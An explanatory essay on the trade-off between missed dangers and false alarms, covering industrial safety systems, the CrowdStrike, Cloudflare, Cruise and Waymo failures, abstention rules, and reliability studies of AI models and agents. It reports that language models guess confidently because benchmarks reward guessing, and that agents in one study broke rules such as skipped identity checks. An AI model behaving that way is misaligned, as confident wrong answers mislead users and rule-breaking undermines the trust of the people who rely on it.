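The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system accepted some missed rescues to avoid unnecessary climbs. Most protective systems can fail in the same two ways, by missing a danger or by acting when there is none, and making one failure rarer tends to make the other more common.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates this with a pipeline that has two shutdown valves, one behind the other. Both are normally open, and in an emergency either can stop the flow even if the other sticks. But either can also stop the flow by closing by mistake, so false stops happen about twice as often as with one valve. An engineer who worried more about false stops could split the pipe into two branches and put a valve on each. If one valve then closed by mistake, the other branch would keep flowing, but in an emergency both valves would have to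 close to stop the flow.

### What happens when the signal disappears

Designers can decide which way many systems fail by choosing what the equipment does when it loses power. In a common arrangement, called de-energise-to-trip, the equipment needs a continuous signal to keep running. Suppose the pipe beyond a valve can withstand only 48 bar. A sensor measures the pressure there and sends the reading to a controller. While the reading is below the limit, the controller passes a current through a coil, which holds the valve open against a spring. When the reading reaches the limit, the controller cuts the current and the spring pushes the valve shut.

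If electric current holds a valve open, a blown fuse, a severed cable or a power cut will close it without any command being sent. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to the railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" if a wire broke. Westinghouse's brake works the same way but uses air pressure instead of current, so a loss of pressure applies the brake.

The arrangement does not protect against hidden failures that leave the signal in place. A short circuit can keep current flowing through the coil after the controller has switched it off. A sensor can freeze at an ordinary reading, so the controller never reacts to the rising pressure. Even if the current stops, a hidden failure such as rust or a snapped spring can keep the valve open.

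A false trip can itself be destructive, as with a system that floods a computer room when it detects a fire. In such cases designers may choose the reverse arrangement, energise-to-trip, in which the water stays off unless a current turns it on. A cut cable disables the protection in this arrangement, so they have to monitor the wiring and provide backup power.

### Four kinds of failure

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, classifies failures by their direction. A safe failure triggers the protection when there is no danger, or makes such a spurious trip more likely. A dangerous failure stops the protection from working when someone needs it. Either kind is detected if automatic diagnostics find it promptly, and undetected if it can remain until a test or an emergency reveals it. Engineers estimate a separate rate for each of the four combinations, which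 for a pressure sensor might look like this:

| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The sensor reads too high, and the controller reports a fault | The sensor reads slightly too high, and nobody notices that a false trip has become more likely |
| Dangerous | The sensor freezes at a normal reading, and a self-test finds the fault within minutes | The sensor freezes at a normal reading, and nobody finds out until the yearly test |

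The rate of dangerous undetected failures usually matters most, because these failures last so long. Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) uses illustrative figures of one day for a repair and six months between tests. With those figures, a dangerous failure that the diagnostics catch disables the protection for a day. One that they miss disables it for three months on average, since it is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests.

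The standard also uses a summary measure, the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either safe or detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

The safe failure fraction, like a success rate, can rise even when a system gets no safer. A sensor with no diagnostics that has 0.01 safe failures and 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year has a safe failure fraction of 33%. Diagnostics that catch 85% of the dangerous failures would raise the fraction to 90% and cut the dangerous undetected rate from 0.02 to 0.003. But a manufacturer could also reach 90% by making the sensor so sensitive that it had 18 times as many safe failures. The dangerous undetected rate would still be 0.02, and the plant would shut down unnecessarily far more often.

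### Letting sensors vote

Diagnostics miss some faults, so engineers often install several sensors and combine their outputs by voting. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant alone. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, two of the three sensors must agree. Engineers compare these arrangements by their average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection will not work when it is needed. IEC 61508 sets target bands for this probability, called safety integrity levels.

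Simplified formulas for it use only the dangerous undetected failure rate of one sensor, *L*, and the time between tests, *T*. The chance that a sensor has failed by time *t* after passing a test is about *Lt*. This chance rises steadily from zero to *LT* just before the next test, so the average for a single sensor is *LT*/2.

If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the protection fails only when both have failed. The chance of that is (*Lt*)², which averages (*LT*)²/3 over the interval because the average of *t*² is *T*²/3. If both sensors have to agree, one failure disables the protection. The chance of that is about 2*Lt*, which averages *LT*. With two-out-of-three voting, the protection fails when any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the average is three times (*LT*)²/3, or (*LT*)².

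PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024), from a magazine for the refining industry, works through an example in which each sensor has 0.02 dangerous undetected failures and 0.01 safe failures a year, and the operators test it once a year:

| Votes needed to trip | Average probability of failure on demand | With *L* = 0.02, *T* = 1 | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | *LT*/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
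| One out of two | (*LT*)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | *LT* | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | (*LT*)² | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

A second sensor can make the system about 75 times less likely to miss a danger or about 100 times less likely to trip falsely, depending on how the engineer wires it, but it makes the other failure twice as common. With three sensors, two-out-of-three voting, where the system trips only if at least two sensors detect danger, makes both failures rarer than with a single sensor. The system misses one danger in 2,500 instead of one in 100, and trips falsely less than once every 3,000 years instead of once every 100 years.

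Two-out-of-three voting still misses three times as many dangers as one-out-of-two voting, so the best choice depends on what each failure costs. Suppose dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years, an explosion would cost $50 million, and a spurious trip costs $200,000 in lost production. The expected loss is then about $4,700 a year with one-out-of-two voting and about $2,100 with two-out-of-three voting, not counting the price of the extra sensor. One-out-of-two voting would have the lower expected loss if a spurious trip cost less than about $68,000.

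The magazine warns readers not to use its equations for real plants. The equations assume that sensors fail independently. The fuller versions in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add repair times and an allowance for common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several sensors together. Real voting systems therefore perform worse than the table indicates, sometimes much worse.

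### Why operators switch protection off

The term "safe failure" is a little misleading, since a spurious trip can lead to harm later. Ye points out that people have to investigate and restart the plant after each trip, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes. Frequent trips also make operators trust the protection less, so they may bypass it temporarily or permanently.

Treating a trip as false can look reasonable to operators. Suppose a badly placed sensor trips a plant once a month, while a real danger arises once in ten years. The operators will see about 120 false trips for every real one, and each will create hours of work. An operator who assumes the next trip is false will almost certainly be right.

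The bypass can easily cancel the benefit of good equipment. If operators switch off the one-out-of-two system in the table for 5% of the year, or about 18 days, it will miss roughly one danger in 20. Every arrangement in the table, even a single sensor, misses fewer than that if it stays on. An engineer who chooses a very sensitive system because of its calculated probability assumes that the operators will put up with it.

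IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, requires designers to specify the highest spurious trip rate they will allow. Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore this requirement. They are preoccupied with the probability of failure on demand, and neither standard provides a formula for spurious trips.

### Doors, passwords and other things that can fail open

A plant can shut down while someone investigates, but other systems have no single state that is safe for everyone. When the power fails in an office building, unlocked doors let people escape a fire but also let thieves in. In security and computing, a system fails open if it lets people or data through when it fails, and fails closed if it blocks them.

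An electric lock can be designed to fail open or closed when it loses power. A magnetic lock needs current to hold the door shut, so it fails open. A lock with a spring-loaded bolt needs current to withdraw the bolt, so it fails closed. Many buildings avoid having to choose by pairing this bolt with a mechanical handle on the inside, so people can always get out but the door stays locked from the outside.

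Computer security has a long tradition of failing closed. arc42, a reference site for software architects, credits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with the principle of fail-safe defaults, which they set out in 1975. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Part of their reasoning was that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An employee left off a list of permitted users by mistake will soon complain, but an intruder left off a list of banned users has no reason to report it.

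The principle is harder to apply when a system locks out a doctor who needs a patient's records in an emergency. Organisations often provide a "break glass" procedure that gives certain staff extra access for urgent work and usually records what they did with it.

### A security update that stopped eight million computers

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for signs of attack, failed closed on a huge scale, though nobody had planned that. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in start-up so it can block malware that launches before ordinary programs. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small data files that describe new methods of attack.

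CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file had 21 fields, but the code that used these files supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In testing, and in the first files that customers received, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches any value, so the software never looked for the missing value. On 19 July the company released a file that required a specific value in that field. When the software tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed.

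A memory fault in an ordinary program closes only that program, but a memory fault in the kernel crashes Windows. Because CrowdStrike's software loads so early, many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. More than 8 million systems went into such loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No customer would have chosen to protect a computer from malware by leaving it unable to start.

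CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the machine. The company also sends new files to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, and it lets customers decide when and where to install them. A gradual release limits how many computers receive a bad file before somebody notices, though it doesn't change what the file does to each one. It also makes the last customers in line wait longer for protection against new attacks, and CrowdStrike sent these files separately from full software updates in order to deliver them quickly.

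### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. One module scores how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a bot, and website owners can block requests with low scores. The module relies on a file of characteristics, called features, which Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new version exceeded the software's limit of 200.

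Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. According to Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the new version returned error pages, so visitors could not reach the sites behind it. The old version kept handling traffic but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as an obvious bot. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned real people away, while those that did not use the scores were unaffected. Passing a request along does little good if its score causes the next program to reject it.

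Cloudflare's login service, Access, also failed closed. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, and no one whose login failed reached the application. For a login service, this is much better than admitting everyone. But the same caution slowed the repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that security systems kept staff from tools they needed to fix the network. Many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that was down. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

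Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do this, engineers turned off an internal testing tool, which triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Customers accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic lost service for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). This time the old version of the software failed and the new one kept working. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) presents the outage as a trade-off between security and reliability, since a rushed fix for a vulnerability may break something.

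In 2026 Cloudflare finished a redesign that keeps its software using the last configuration file that worked if a new one is unreadable, which the company calls failing stale. The software fails open or closed only if no earlier file is available, and the choice depends on whether a reduced service would be better than none. The bot module now fails open. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually and has created emergency access routes for 18 important internal services. More than 200 staff practised using these routes in April 2026.

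Failing stale works well for bot detection, because yesterday's description of a bot is still mostly right today. It would work poorly for a list of cancelled passwords, because a thief could keep using a stolen password until the list was updated. Failing open is also risky during an attack, because an attacker who can make the filter fail can then get past it.

Failing closed doesn't necessarily keep people out, however. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected organisations to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo the emergency changes. Like plant operators who bypass a sensor, people will find a way round a security system that stops them working, and their workaround may be less secure than a planned fail-open mode.

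### Where should a driverless car stop?

Driverless cars are a harder case because a stopped car may be safe in one place and a hazard in another. Developers often program a car in difficulty to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this name overstates how safe the car must be. Under the industry document that defines the term, the car need only come to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

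On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at almost 19 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and begun to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

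An engineering firm that Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure. The car did what it was designed to do after a side impact, although none had occurred. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were keen to get cars out of the road because the public had strongly criticised earlier incidents in which its cars stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision it detects, even when there is pressure to clear the road.

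Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, recalled 950 cars and changed their software. It said a car with the new software would have stayed where it was after the October crash (NHTSA, *PE23018 Close Resume*, 2025). Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles (James, *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software*, 2023).

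Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by standing still. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them and that waiting cars added to the congestion.

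The city's account is much less favorable to Waymo. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. The 7,000 successful crossings don't measure this harm, because they don't show how long the other cars stood still or what they blocked.

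A queue for remote help can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 50 people each answer one request a minute. If 45 requests arrive every minute, most cars will get an answer quickly. If 60 arrive, the queue will grow by ten a minute, and after an hour 600 cars will be waiting, the newest of them for 12 minutes. Some will block each other. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars in pictures from that day. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately.

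Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". How much safety this gives up depends on how often the remote staff used to overrule the car. If they nearly always told it to go ahead, the requests mostly caused delay.

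A Waymo manager also told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company can add remote staff when demand rises, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). More staff would let the system cope with a larger power cut, although a big enough one could still overwhelm it.

Cruise programmed its cars to stay put more often and Waymo programmed its cars to do so less often, but both changes make sense. Serious collisions are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so remote staff can usually respond promptly, and a short wait does far less harm than dragging someone along the road. A power cut affects every car in the area at about the same time, and hundreds of cars pausing together can block a neighbourhood even if one car pausing would be harmless. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their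 depots in groups. Being parked off the road was the safe state for the fleet, and the cars had to keep driving to reach it.

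## Recognising a likely failure and handing over

When a Waymo car contacts remote staff about a dark traffic signal, it hands over a decision that it might get wrong. Handing over can make a technique safer without making the technique itself more accurate. Suppose the pharmacy's label software, which gets 99% of labels right, sets aside the 50 labels in every 1,000 that it rates most likely to be wrong, and a pharmacist translates those by hand. If eight of the software's ten errors are among those 50, only two are left in the other 950. The pharmacist spends most of the extra time on the 42 labels that the software would have got right.

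Computer scientists call it abstention when a system gives no answer because it is likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, which is 95% in this example.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, abstaining costs 1 unit because somebody else has to do the work, and a wrong answer costs 20. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 20 × (1 − *p*) on average, while abstaining always costs 1. Answering is cheaper when

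20 × (1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 0.95.

Answering has an average loss of 2 units at 90% confidence, twice the loss from abstaining, and 0.4 units at 98%. More generally, if the loss is *a* for abstaining and *e* for an error, the system should answer only when its confidence *p* is above 1 − *a*/*e*. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked out the trade-off between errors and abstentions in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

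The system only needs to estimate *p* well enough to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, which they seldom are, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. A system that reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time will answer when it should abstain if the threshold lies between those two figures.

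The downside of abstaining also depends on who takes over. If the pharmacist gets 10% of the difficult labels wrong, handing one over adds 1 unit of work and an average of 2 units of harm. The threshold then drops from 95% to 85%, because the software's doubtful answer is sometimes better than a tired pharmacist's.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the remaining answers. Plotting error rate against coverage shows how much the error rate falls as the system abstains more often.

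A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right could answer those 80 and decline the rest if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. If it answered 90, ten would be wrong, an error rate of 11%, and if it answered all 100, the rate would be 20%. If its confidence had nothing to do with being right, the error rate would stay at about 20% however many questions it declined. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare classifiers with the ideal case and trace the shortfall to several causes, including inherently unpredictable questions, a model that is too weak, and confidence scores that rank the answers in the wrong order.

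Calibration is easily confused with discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. If it instead gave every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 50%, it would be poorly calibrated, but a user could avoid every mistake by ignoring answers below 55%.

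Developers often recalibrate a model by rescaling its confidence, so that 99% becomes, say, 85%. Rabanser and Papernot show that this does little to improve the curve, because rescaling rarely changes which answers have the lowest confidence. It does help a user of Chow's rule find the right point on the curve. Improving the curve requires new information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

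Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, managed this on one set of trivia questions. They left the answers of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate component to judge them. The share of questions answered was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% when using the model's own recalibrated confidence, and the error rate among those answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. On a second set of questions, without retraining or recalibration, the new component still beat the old method but scored worse than a system that never answers.

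### Why language models guess

Chatbots are known for stating falsehoods confidently, which AI researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation. A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. By this analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

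Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures and the values of 1 and 20 given above.

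| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 46% | 24% |
| Cost per 100 questions | 572 | 1,501 |

o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it gives wrong answers almost three times as often. At these costs, even the more careful model is a bad choice, because a system that never answered would cost only 100.

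Models have since become far more knowledgeable. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests subjects such as law, health and software engineering, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. It also has the highest net score, 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. That rate was only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 8% for a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B, lower than for nearly all of its much larger rivals.

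A model that knows less can find it easier to recognise its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, in which each error cancels one right answer, was slightly lower. Whether that is a step backwards depends on the user, because this scoring suits someone who wants an answer whenever it is at least 50% likely to be right. A user who loses 1 unit when the model abstains and 20 when it is wrong would lose about 240 units per 100 questions from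 Fable 5.2's errors alone. This user would also be better off if the model never answered, unless it became more cautious when told about these losses.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target *t*. A right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A target of 95% gives a penalty of 19, which is equivalent to the costs of 0, 1 and 20 (each score is 1 minus the cost). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which grades commercial products that answer questions from a company's documents, uses a penalty of 4 and hence a threshold of 80%. Stating the target allows a single model to serve users with different costs. Developers who train a model with one fixed penalty generally have to retrain or replace it when the cost of an error changes, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit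 Confidence Targets* (2026). Neither approach will help much if the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks by using software tools, may pay a refund by mistake before anyone can check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents had become more dependable as they became more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other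 researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate AI model read the records of what the agents had done and looked for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check. From all this they calculated twelve measures:

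| Property | Measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | Little improvement; outcomes still vary from run to run |
| Robustness | Success after tool failures, format changes and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with failures and new formats, but many stumble over rewording |
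| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both | Better calibration; better discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm the violations do | Far fewer violations in the newest models; serious ones are rare |

Overall, two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues use that word more broadly than most engineers do. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Full marks for constant failure make sense because a user can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones,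 perhaps because larger models know more ways of tackling a task.

The results for confidence matter most for handing over. An agent might now correctly estimate that it will fail three tasks in ten but still be poor at predicting which three. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, where models had improved at it, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which tasks to pass to a person. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, and with just 26 tasks, that result is fairly uncertain. The study relied on agents' own ratings because ordinary customers can get nothing else. Developers who can look inside a model may be able to detect its uncertainty more accurately.

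Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. They calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, where 1 is the most severe, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 would score 0.99 for safety. If its average on the other three properties was 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. They propose treating safety as a hard limit instead, so that high scores on other properties can't offset a serious failure such as deleting a database.

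### Handing over to a simpler controller

If a system's own confidence is a poor guide, a separate monitor can decide when it should hand over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the work most of the time. It may be fast and efficient, but nobody can prove that it is safe, so a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. The monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still rescue the system. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software written for that aircraft and a second controller based on the older 747. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

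The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller still has enough room to act, so it can work without analysing the complex controller's behaviour or detecting its mistakes. For example, a warehouse robot might move at up to 4 metres a second under the control of a learned program. The simple controller brakes, slowing the robot by 2 metres a second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop from top speed. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every half second, the robot can travel 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller whenever an obstacle is less than 6 metres away.

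Suppose a careless engineer sets the limit at 4 metres, the stopping distance. At one check the obstacle is 5 metres away, so the monitor does nothing. At the next it is 3 metres away. The brakes come on immediately, but the robot still hits the obstacle at 2 metres a second. Every part has worked as designed, but the switch came too late. A sensor that overestimates the distance by 2 metres would have the same effect even with the correct limit.

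The brakes may also be weaker than the engineer assumed. If a wet floor halves their force, the robot needs 8 metres to stop, so switching at 6 metres is too late as well. Verifying the simple controller shows only that it works under the conditions the proof assumes.

An engineer can allow for all this with a larger margin, but the robot will then brake for obstacles it would have steered round. If the limit is 15 metres in a warehouse with aisles 12 metres long, the simple controller will run the robot almost all the time, and the company will have paid for a learned program it hardly uses. The monitor can fail in the same two ways as a pressure sensor in a chemical plant, and operators are just as tempted to switch it off.

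The two-stage calculation by Agrawal and colleagues meets the same condition, since a slower component can always make up the total. Both designs require someone to calculate the point of no return. Engineers can do this for braking distances, but nobody knows how to do it for a chatbot's medical advice, where it is unclear which sentence makes the harm unavoidable. A simple controller also needs a safe state to aim for, and San Francisco's stalled robotaxis showed that stopping is not always safe.

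### Handing over to a person

Where no simple controller can do the job, the fallback is usually a person. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between assistants, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, and autonomous systems, whose output is the final action. A programmer can delete a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but the same mistake by an unattended agent goes straight into the company's database. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became so popular while still fairly unreliable.

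The argument assumes that the person will notice the failures and know what to do about them, which psychologists have doubted for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard, because the skills it requires fade without practice and operators who have not been controlling the process have little feel for its current state. They also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did before the automation. One of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the most spending on training.

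Bainbridge argued mainly from experience in process control and from earlier research. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues later tested part of the argument in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). The more of a task was automated, the better people performed while the automation worked, and their workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, people who had been relying on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when the automation recommended or chose actions rather than only helping people interpret information. That suggests a practical compromise in which a machine points out what it has noticed and a person decides what to do, though this gives up some of the benefit during normal operation, which is most of the time.

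Experts can also be misled by wrong automated suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital would be wrong to count these radiologists as an independent check on the AI, although people may take more care with real patients than in an experiment.

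There is less evidence that experts lose skill than that they lose attention. The best-known recent study, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covers four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for highlighting possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

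A fall of six percentage points would mean a lot of missed adenomas, but the study can't establish that the AI caused it, because the researchers did not assign patients at random. The people examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with the tool, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Either the tool was useless in these centres, which would be surprising given its record in randomised trials, or something else changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to highlight things. That habit would do just as much harm as a lost skill when the tool was unavailable, but it might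 be easier to reverse.

### How 99% can be worse than 90%

These effects can make a supervised technique more dangerous as it improves. Technique B, the pharmacy's other label software, gets 90% of labels right, so it makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 labels. Suppose the pharmacist checks carefully because mistakes are so frequent, and catches 98 of them. If each mistake caught counts as a loss of 10 units and each one missed as a loss of 1,000, the total loss is 2,980 units.

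An update now raises the success rate to 99%, so 1,000 labels contain only ten mistakes. The pharmacist may go a whole morning without seeing one, and starts to skim. If five of the ten get through, the loss is 5,050 units, about 70% more than before the update, although the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. The update increases the loss whenever the pharmacist catches less than about 71% of the mistakes.

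In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If the pharmacist missed mistakes at the same rates, 16 would get through at a 90% success rate and only three at 99%, so the update would still be a clear improvement.

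After a tenfold cut in mistakes, the number that get through can rise only if the share missed rises more than tenfold, which is impossible if the person was already missing more than a tenth of them. So the danger is greatest where human checking used to be very good, and boredom alone is usually not enough to cause it. The update may have removed the gibberish and left the mistakes that look like good instructions, or the pharmacist may have forgotten how to translate the labels. Or the manager may see the 99% accuracy and send ten times as many labels through the same pharmacist. There would then be 100 mistakes again, and at a miss rate of 30%, the number reaching patients would rise from 16 to 30.

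A company can check for this by measuring the catch rate. Airport scanners sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag, which tests the screeners and gives them something to find. A pharmacy could mix deliberately wrong labels in with the real ones, as long as it removed any that the pharmacist missed. Regular practice without the software, which Bainbridge recommended for industrial operators, would help keep up the skill.

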